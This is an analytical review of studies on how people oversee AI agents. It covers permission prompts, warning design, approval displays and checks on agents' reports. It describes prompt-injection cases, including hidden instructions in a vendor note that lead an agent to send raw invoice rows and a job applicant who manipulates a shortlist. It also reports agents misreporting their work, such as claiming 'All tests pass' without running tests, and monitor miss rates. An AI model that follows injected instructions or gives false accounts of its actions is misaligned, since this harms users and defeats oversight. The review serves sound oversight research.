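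People report varying levels of care when agents ask for approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

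Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, as long as dangerous requests don't look routine.

### Misses and false alarms in a browser game

A browser game offers some evidence on which commands people recognise as dangerous. The player supervises an imaginary coding agent for 60 seconds, approving or denying its commands, and loses points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but some kinds were much easier to spot than others.

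| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Opening the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

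Players missed `npm run analyze` more than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. Programmers routinely type commands of this form. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and such a script is usually harmless. In the game, the script also sent a report to an outside server. Players could have seen this in the agent's log, which displayed the script just above the prompt.

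The game had three threats that used a familiar name. Players missed them 52.5% of the time, even though the evidence was on the screen, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that send data out or run untrusted code.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and identifies uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of them. These prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script.

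Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. They refused a command to free a network port 43% of the time, and one that pointed the package installer at a company's internal server 59% of the time.

Players seem to have judged commands largely by how they looked, which may explain both kinds of error. `rm -rf` is notorious because it deletes files without confirmation, and players were good at stopping it when it would wipe the machine. But many also stopped it when it was harmless, and approved `npm run` when it was harmful. If they were judging by appearance, more vigilance alone would lead them to stop more harmless commands as well as more harmful ones.

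Some commands have no single right answer because they can be dangerous on one machine and harmless on another. One such command displays a shell profile, a file of personal settings for the command line where some programmers keep passwords. Players split almost evenly over it, with 45.9% approving it.

Wauters also found that players improved over the first few commands of a run and then missed more threats towards the end. He suggests fatigue as the cause but notes that players may have been rushing to beat the clock. Rushing seems at least as likely in a game that lasts a minute.

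The data are also limited because the players chose to take part, and anyone who played again would have seen some of the same 37 threats. Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the page that introduces the game, mentions a few forged scores, including one from a player who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a 60-second game. These limits probably don't explain the large differences between commands.

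### Why players caught more than the testers

Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate, even though they had only a few seconds per decision. The most obvious difference is that the players knew what to look for. The game's introduction calls the player "the last line of defense" and asks how well they can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their work.

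Threats were also far more common in the game, where they made up about 34% of the commands. A tester who had already seen 50 prompts met one dangerous command in 51, or about 2%. The prevalence effect alone would lead people to miss more threats when threats are that rare.

When a third of all commands are threats, it also makes sense to refuse anything doubtful. Of the players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so partly by blocking many safe commands as well.

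Two smaller experiments fall between the trial and the game. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Twenty of them saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked one group of 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each action of a simulated personal assistant. Some actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

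| Experiment | What people were doing | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Safe or required requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts as interruptions | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Reviewing requests | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
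| Wauters | Hunting for threats in a game | About 34% | About 66% | 43% to 59% for three safe commands |

People stopped far more bad requests when judging them was the whole task and bad ones were common. The experiments also differ in their participants, their stakes and what counts as a bad request, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of being forewarned from the effect of frequent threats. The results suggest that the testers' low catch rate was not mainly due to a lack of ability. Many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one, but permission prompts usually appear while they are trying to do something else.

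Even an attentive user can miss a dangerous action if the approval prompt leaves out key information. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful reading of the prompt would not reveal the problem.

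## What must a warning or approval request say?

The user would have refused to send report.csv to the auditor if the approval request had mentioned that the file contained raw invoice rows. An approval request has to include such facts. But research on browser and installation warnings shows that people often miss facts that are on the screen, and that they can do the safe thing without understanding why.

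### Design can change behaviour without improving understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google researchers rewrote and redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in 2014. They wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, to heed it. They replaced a technical paragraph about certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced".

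The researchers then showed different versions to users of Chrome's pre-release editions.

| Text | Design | Warnings shown | Share heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the share of warnings that people heeded by about one percentage point, and the new design raised it by another 26. The text may have helped slightly more than that, because the new wording also made the button for continuing a little larger. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the rise, although most users saw no more than one such warning a month.

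The new text hardly changed people's understanding. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, the researchers asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email could lead to malware or to a hacker reading the email. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, about the rate expected from random guessing, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on Facebook, 12% of people shown the new text gave the intended answer, photos posted by friends, and 75% chose "all of the above". Results for the old text were similar.

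The redesign made many more people turn back, but they were little better at judging when they should. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the redesign may have stopped people at harmless sites as often as at dangerous ones. That is tolerable for a browser warning, where turning back usually causes little inconvenience. It would be worse for an agent's permission prompts, because nearly all of those requests are probably safe, and a design that steers everyone towards refusing would mostly block work the user wants.

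### Concrete threats

Wording mattered more in other research. In a 2014 post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, David Modic and Ross Anderson reported that people ignored a warning that a page "might harm your computer" but paid attention to one that said the page would try to steal their bank and credit card details. Threatpost's *Using Psychology To Create A Better Malware Warning* reports that the pair showed more than 500 people versions of a Chrome warning that variously used a concrete threat, a vague threat, an appeal to authority or social influence.

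The concrete threat worked best. Authority had some effect. People who trusted the browser's maker would avoid a page that its security team had confirmed as malicious. Social influence did not seem to work. Softpedia's *Security Warnings Should Be Fewer But Better Researchers Say* quotes the paper's conclusion that coercion is likely to be counterproductive.

This seems to conflict with the Chrome experiment, in which the new text was also concrete but made almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that wording affects only people who read it. Study participants may well read a warning in full, but Felt and colleagues note that Chrome users decide on half of all certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds. The threats also differ, since stolen bank details are easier to imagine than an intercepted connection. Modic and Anderson's post ranks the wordings but doesn't give the size of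 the differences, so the advantage of concrete wording could be large or small.

The concrete warnings in both experiments described a loss. Neither experiment compared them with warnings that presented the same fact as a gain, such as "Go back to keep your passwords private". The concrete warnings may therefore have worked because of their detail, the threat of loss, or both.

### Making people look at the part that matters

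If people don't read a request, a designer can try to draw their eyes to the line that should determine whether they approve it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of doing this in *Your Attention Please*. They paid people online to review three games on outside websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, where people saw what looked like a Windows prompt to install a Microsoft program. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters, for others.

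The box was reached by 2,277 people. With an ordinary design, 61% installed the program from the fake publisher and 63% from the real one, so the misspelt name made almost no difference. Two of the more successful designs reduced installations from the fake publisher far more than those from the real one. In one, a yellow highlight moved from the install button to the publisher's name, and the button stayed disabled for five seconds. Installations from the fake publisher fell to 31%, while 60% still installed the genuine program. Making people retype the publisher's name had almost exactly the same effect. This is stronger evidence than the Chrome result because it includes safe cases.

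But noticing the fake name did not always stop people from installing the program. Of the 31 who installed it after retyping the name, 23 could later pick that name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had recognised the errors in the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A second experiment, with 573 people, was less encouraging. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to read every file on the computer. Making people retype the permission cut approval of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approval of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. Only about 30 people saw each retyping version, so these figures are rough. Still, much of the apparent gain in safety seems to have come from people giving up on the tedious retyping.

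In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues deliberately habituated participants by having them dismiss the same box as many times as they could. One line in the box counted their clicks, then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with an ordinary box followed the instruction the first time it appeared. When the line was printed in yellow on black, which had worked fairly well on people seeing it for the first time, 15% followed it. With designs that imposed a delay or made people interact with the line, between 44% and 74% did.

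*Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who saw the box only a few times. Habituation weakened the ordinary box and some of the attention-getting designs, but not the two that forced people to interact with the changed text. Someone who has to retype a word can hardly avoid reading it, even if they have learned to ignore a bright colour.

One design slowed people down by requiring them to sweep the mouse across the text, which took a median of 37 seconds on the first attempt and under five seconds with practice. A delay of a few seconds is easy to justify before an agent deletes a database, but not before every command.

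All of these designs also assume that the box contains the fact the user needs to decide, and that the designer knows where it appears. In an installation box, the one obvious candidate is the publisher. But a user who had to retype "report.csv" or the auditor's address would read it carefully and still have no reason to refuse.

### A warning can arrive at a bad moment

People also handle warnings worse when they are busy. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, taught 24 people which software permissions to reject, then scanned their brains while showing them permission warnings. When a warning appeared while they were trying to remember a seven-digit code, they responded wrongly 22.9% of the time. The error rate was 8.8% when the warning appeared just after they had recalled the code, close to the 7.4% with no code to remember. Everyone had passed a quiz on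 the permissions beforehand, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors. Interruptions also reduced activity in a brain region involved in long-term memory, and the reduction tended to be larger in people whose errors increased more.

The researchers then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test. While 856 people watched and described a short video online, Chrome's real offer to remove unwanted software appeared at one of nine moments. People ignored it less often at each of the five quieter moments than at any of the four busy ones. They ignored it 22% of the time while waiting for a page to load and 44% just after the video, compared with 78% while typing and 87% while copying a code from one page to another.

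"Ignored" here means the person clicked neither button. Jenkins and colleagues counted "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message when they suspected it was malware. The online experiment is good evidence that timing affects whether people deal with a message. The evidence that better timing improves their decisions comes from the scanner experiment, which was much smaller and more artificial.

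An agent asks for permission when it reaches the action, and by then the user has often turned to something else. Software could hold the request until she finishes typing or switches windows, if the agent can wait. Waiting works better for a deletion than for a payment request that expires in eight minutes.

### Why a command is a poor description of its effect

Programming agents usually ask for approval by showing the command they are about to run. This tells the user too little, as many of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* illustrate. The reports cover 13 agent products and date from February 2024 to March 2026.

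A command names an operation, but its effect also depends on the files it uses. `cargo build` is the standard command for compiling a program written in Rust. If one of the project's outside components is malicious, the same command can change the user's settings and read her SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The prompt looks the same whether or not the build is harmless, so rereading it won't reveal the danger.

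Different commands can also have the same effect, so someone who has learned to watch for `rm` may not recognise that `find -delete` or a line of Python can delete files too. Small details of notation also matter. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's entire home directory, because "~" is the command line's abbreviation for that directory.

Long commands also hide simple effects. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a single file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and then searched for both words. The prompt could have described the effect in one line by naming the file to be changed and showing the old and new words. Tool names have the same weakness, because "Send file" looks the same whether the file contains totals or every invoice.

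Missing prompts were a factor in more of the reports than uninformative prompts were. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking, so a better request would have helped only if it had led the user to keep prompts on. These counts come from public complaints, so they don't measure how often either problem occurs.

YoloFS, an experimental file system by the same researchers, lets an agent run a command but sets the resulting changes aside. The user then sees which files the agent modified, deleted or renamed, rather than having to guess what the command would do, and decides whether to keep the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user beforehand, naming the file and the operation regardless of which command caused it. Emails and payments are harder because the user has to decide on them before they take effect.

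### One request, shown in four ways

The invoice case shows what an approval request for such an action would need to contain. The user tells the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent opens the invoices, reads a vendor's note, and follows hidden instructions in the note by copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to read the invoices and the note, create files, and use the sending tool, and the auditor is an approved recipient. The user has forbidden only the combination of these steps, which sends raw rows in report.csv to someone outside the company.

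To notice this, software has to remember where the contents of each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does so with a simple rule. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind a file *z*, and the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The new file's record includes the sources of everything that went into it, so the record for report.csv still lists the raw rows, however harmless the file's name sounds.

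Their experiment compared the conventional prompt with three fuller versions. Each of the four versions went to 20 of the 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

| Version | What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
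|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool's precise inputs as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's original instruction and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | The same facts as the full log, linked and summed up in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

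In the invoice case, the consequence version quoted the user's instruction and listed the exact transfer. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the approved auditor. It did not call this a violation, so the person still had to compare the statement with the instruction.

Unlike in the Chrome experiment, comprehension improved along with behaviour. People's confidence also became better calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome, fell from 0.210 with the conventional version to 0.143 with the consequence version.

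Giving people more facts accounted for 22.5 of the about 31 percentage points by which unsafe approvals fell. But the full log added both the history and a reminder of what the user had asked for. The reminder alone might account for much of the log's advantage, especially when the problem is a forbidden recipient, which people can spot without the history. Testing a version with the instruction but no log would settle this, and that version would be quicker to read.

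### Why the benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain

The last step matters most for the theory because the full log and the consequence statement contained the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence statement. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence statement reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

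A difference of ten approvals is too small to rule out luck. Even if the 240 decisions had been independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points either way, which is larger than the difference itself. They were not independent, because the same scenarios recurred and each person made six decisions, so one or two careless volunteers in one group could shift the result noticeably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the researchers would have needed roughly 450 unsafe requests per version instead of 120. By the same rough arithmetic, the 22.5-point fall between the conventional prompt and the full log is too large to attribute to chance.

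The analysis was also exploratory, with no plan registered in advance. The consequence statement had no advantage when a violation depended on a link across several steps, which is where it might have been most useful. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps.

The fuller versions also had drawbacks. People took about twice as long to decide with the consequence version as with the conventional one, and they refused 14.2% of safe requests instead of 8.3%, although the difference in refusals could also be due to chance. These rates probably would not carry over to real use, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people pay less attention when dangerous requests are rare. If they did carry over, then in 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, the consequence version would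 catch about three more dangerous actions but add nearly 60 refusals of safe ones and close to five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments and outgoing files, but hardly for routine edits.

### Who writes the request?

An agent could easily write a consequence statement itself. In the invoice case, it might ask to "send the reconciled summary to your auditor", which is shorter and clearer than any log but false. The hidden instructions that made the agent copy the rows could also shape how it describes the file. An agent describing its own action chooses which fact to put first and which to leave out. It will tend to present approval as the way to finish the job, so the user sees what she would gain by approving but not what she might lose.

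An agent's account of its actions can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. An agent that hasn't read a build script can't describe what the script will do, even if it is honest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of an agent that announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Hossain and colleagues use a monitor that records the agent's actions and builds the statement from that record instead of the agent's own account. The text the agent reads cannot alter the record. They did not compare these statements with ones written by the agent, so it is unknown how many more dangerous requests people would approve if they relied on the agent's account. The case for using recorded facts therefore rests on the reasoning that an attacker can influence what the agent writes but not the record. An experiment could measure the difference by having a hijacked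 agent write one kind of statement, building the other from the record, and giving both the same length and layout.

Recorded facts can also be useless to the reader, as a raw command can be, or misleading even when true. For example, "built from raw invoice rows" could describe both a permitted file of totals and a forbidden file of copied rows, because the agent has to add up the rows to get the totals. The request has to make clear whether the agent copied the rows or only summed them.

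The record may also be incomplete. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 safe actions. It detected 86% of violations that build up over several steps, but only 60% without the record of where files came from and 64% when it could see only part of the agent's activity. A user who has come to trust the consequence statements may not open the evidence behind them, and would then miss whatever the monitor missed. The experiment with volunteers used only correct statements, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this risk with deliberately wrong ones.

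The agent's account is still useful because a log can show that a file is about to leave the company but not why. A request could take the file, the recipient and the effect from the log, and show the reason separately, labeled as the agent's. The approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent later changes the recipient or the attachment, the software should check the action again before anything leaves.

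## Do people notice when an agent deceives them or gets the work wrong?

A permission prompt at least requires the user to make a judgement, but an agent does much of its work without asking for approval. For example, a user might ask an agent to shortlist job applicants, and it reads the CVs and returns three names with reasons. If one applicant has used prompt injection to move himself to the top, the list still looks normal to her.

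Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that delegation changes the question people ask. Someone who receives an unexpected email may wonder "Is this safe?", while someone who has given an agent a job mostly wants to know "Is this done?" A manipulated shortlist easily passes as done. The attack also targets the agent first, so it has already succeeded by the time the user looks at the result, and she may never see the text that misled the agent.

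### Three kinds of warning in HAT-Lab

To find out how often people notice, Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with inboxes, documents and code. They recruited 303 people online and had each of them use an agent for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing ways to travel. In every task, the researchers attacked the agent by hiding instructions in material it read, tampering with its memory or altering the description of one of its tools. In trial runs with the model they used, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time.

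Each participant saw one kind of warning throughout. For each task, participants said whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and if so, what.

| Warning | How it appeared | Sensed a problem | Correctly identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and short warning with every reply | 20.0% | In between |
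| Interactive alert | A dialog that interrupted the user when output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 17.2% |

People sensed nothing wrong three times out of four, even when a dialog stopped them and required a response. The disclaimer barely worked as a warning, since only 24% of the people who got it said they had noticed it. One participant explained that they had been "more focused on solving problems".

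The alert seemed to help most when checking was easy. In a cover-letter task, the attack left an odd spelling in the letter, and 40% of people who saw the alert sensed a problem, compared with 6.3% of those who saw the disclaimer. In a web-search task, the figures were 50% and 9.8%. The alert made less difference when people compared travel prices (15% against 7.9%) or answered email (15% against 9.3%). Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make the danger easy to verify.

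That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people and 40% is eight. The researchers also did not measure how hard each task was to check. In the email task, the agent deleted the incriminating messages, so its work may have been hard to check because little evidence remained.

### What counted as noticing

Li and colleagues counted a person as sensing a problem if they answered "yes" or "unsure". Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell how many people would have said "unsure" about an honest agent. Someone who had just dismissed an alert might also have answered "yes" because of the alert. The identification rates are more informative because people had to describe what was wrong. Neither measure shows whether anyone prevented the harm.

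The percentages also appear to be shares of tasks, although the paper presents them as shares of participants. The 8.6% reported for the 183 people who saw the disclaimer doesn't correspond to a whole number of people, but it matches 47 of their 549 tasks. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) sensed a problem, presumably in at least one of their three tasks, so people seem somewhat more alert than the headline figure suggests.

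A more serious problem is that the paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce a split that uneven. If the researchers recruited extra people for the disclaimer group at another time, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The gap between the disclaimer and the two stronger warnings is too large to be due to chance alone, but the reminder and the alert differ by only nine tasks out of 180, so the study can't show which of those two works better.

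Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical experts noticed problems less often than other people. With the disclaimer, experts sensed a problem in 6.8% of tasks and others in 9.6% (roughly 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. With the other two warnings, the gaps were three and four percentage points, on far fewer tasks. People with postgraduate degrees did noticeably worse than those without (4.6% against 10.7%), but having a degree doesn't necessarily make someone an expert in the task.

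Another claim is that people know which tasks are risky but behave no more safely in them. Participants rated the attack in a medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet sensed a problem only 7.3% of the time. But the published questionnaire for the cover-letter task describes the manipulation before asking how severe it is. If the other questionnaires did the same, the ratings reflect what people thought after learning of the attack and are weak evidence of what they knew while working. If participants answered such questions between tasks, they would also have been forewarned for the next one, and the true detection rates would be even lower.

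About three-quarters of participants said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems in AI output, but they sensed a problem about as often as the rest did.

### When a warning reassures

People who missed the attacks often said they trusted AI more after the experiment, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues suggest that these people took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system.

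There are other explanations. People who missed every attack believed they had just finished three tasks successfully, which would increase most people's trust. The alert may also have helped the more sceptical participants notice the attack, leaving a particularly trusting group among those who missed it. A better test would give everyone an honest agent, show warnings to a random half, and compare how carefully the two groups check its work afterwards. This is worth testing because people who take an alert as proof that the system is monitoring for danger may check less when no alert appears.

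### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

HAT-Lab relied on what people said they had noticed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 36 programmers did when a coding agent gave them faulty work.

Each programmer completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it failed the automated checks and a comment explained the problem. The last two had silent faults, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

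The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. They readily spotted the visible failures, but they had to get the checks to pass before moving on.

Most of them did try to check the code, as the table shows.

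| How far the programmer got | Silent faults, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People who had not run a targeted check fixed two more faults. The largest group who missed a fault had checked something, but nothing specific to the task. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the fault but didn't realise what it meant.

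People had some sense of how much checking they had done. Sixteen of them caught one silent fault and missed another, and they rated their checking nearly a point more thorough, out of five, for the fault they caught. They were much worse at judging whether they had checked enough.

Programming skill helped here, contrary to the "Expert's Paradox". Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

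A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one. They improved more clearly after the researchers showed everyone their results halfway through. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of this, and their confidence hardly changed.

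The overall 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since programmers fixed 8% of them in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The faults were ordinary bugs, planted in small exercises with little at stake. But many security flaws also leave a program working normally, so a person who stops checking once the program runs would miss them.

### A clearer display can raise confidence without catching more errors

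If people check the wrong things, a better view of the agent's work might help. Many agents display a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and often screenshots. Salerno and colleagues found that displayed reasoning helps only when people can keep up with it. One interviewee felt that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried to improve the trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first study used the ordinary trace of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and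 none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing an agent's finished work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that had clickable citations, and 65% with a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. But people saw different questions with each design, so some of the gap could be due to how hard the questions were.

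For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people judged answers with both this display and the ordinary one. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

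The new display changed people's confidence more than their accuracy. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new display. With the ordinary trace, they were more confident when they accepted a correct answer, averaging 5.05. With the new display, their average confidence was almost the same whether the answer they accepted was correct or wrong, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake.

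The result is based on only about 11 mistaken acceptances with each display, and the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. A plausible cause is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's own trace, even when the trace was wrong. People who correctly spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, which would be useful, but this estimate is also uncertain. A designer who judged the display by speed or confidence would probably call it a success, even though people accepted as many wrong answers as before.

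### Can an agent's own report replace inspection?

Many people in the first of these studies skipped the agent's trace and looked mainly at the final result. One participant who did read the trace believed its record of three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The typical message made four claims about a session of 59 actions. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also asked a language model to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the message alone. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

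A summary is partly meant to leave things out, since a message listing all 59 actions would be as tedious as the log. For security, mentioning the few actions that could do harm matters more than listing every action. About 0.3% of the actions in these sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't separately report how many of these the agents mentioned, which would be more useful than the overall 9.4%.

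Some messages also claimed things that had not happened. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another said it had uploaded its changes, but the log showed no upload. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for only 36. They had chosen the claims to cover the different verdicts given by an automatic checker, a language model, so this is not an overall error rate. The checker had accepted 66 of the same claims, which suggests that a second model may accept too many unsupported claims to be a reliable check on an agent's report.

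Developers catch some of coding agents' false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers visibly objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that it had succeeded when it hadn't. That share grew over time, even as objections in general became less common. The data exclude false reports that nobody noticed, so they can't show what proportion people catch.

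Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan. They treat the report *R*, the plan *P* and the log *L* as sequences of action types, such as reading and writing, and calculate

*drift* = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. Scores rose as the agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

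The formula itself produces part of that correlation. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. The report then shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the score cannot be above zero. Only agents that departed from their plans could get a positive score. The drift may well be real, but the correlation makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

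A report can still help a user decide what to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software should flag claims about results when the log contains no action that verified them. It would flag "All tests pass," for example, if the agent had not run any tests. This kind of report may be enough for a routine edit that is easy to undo, but before a payment or a deletion, the user needs to see the recorded action itself.

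### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

A person watching an agent can step in to prevent harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked consent box for sharing personal data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

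People avoided more of the traps when overseeing the agent. The avoidance rate was higher for ten of the 16 designs, the same for four and lower for two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.) For settings that were harmful by default, such as the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Each rate is based on only about a dozen people.

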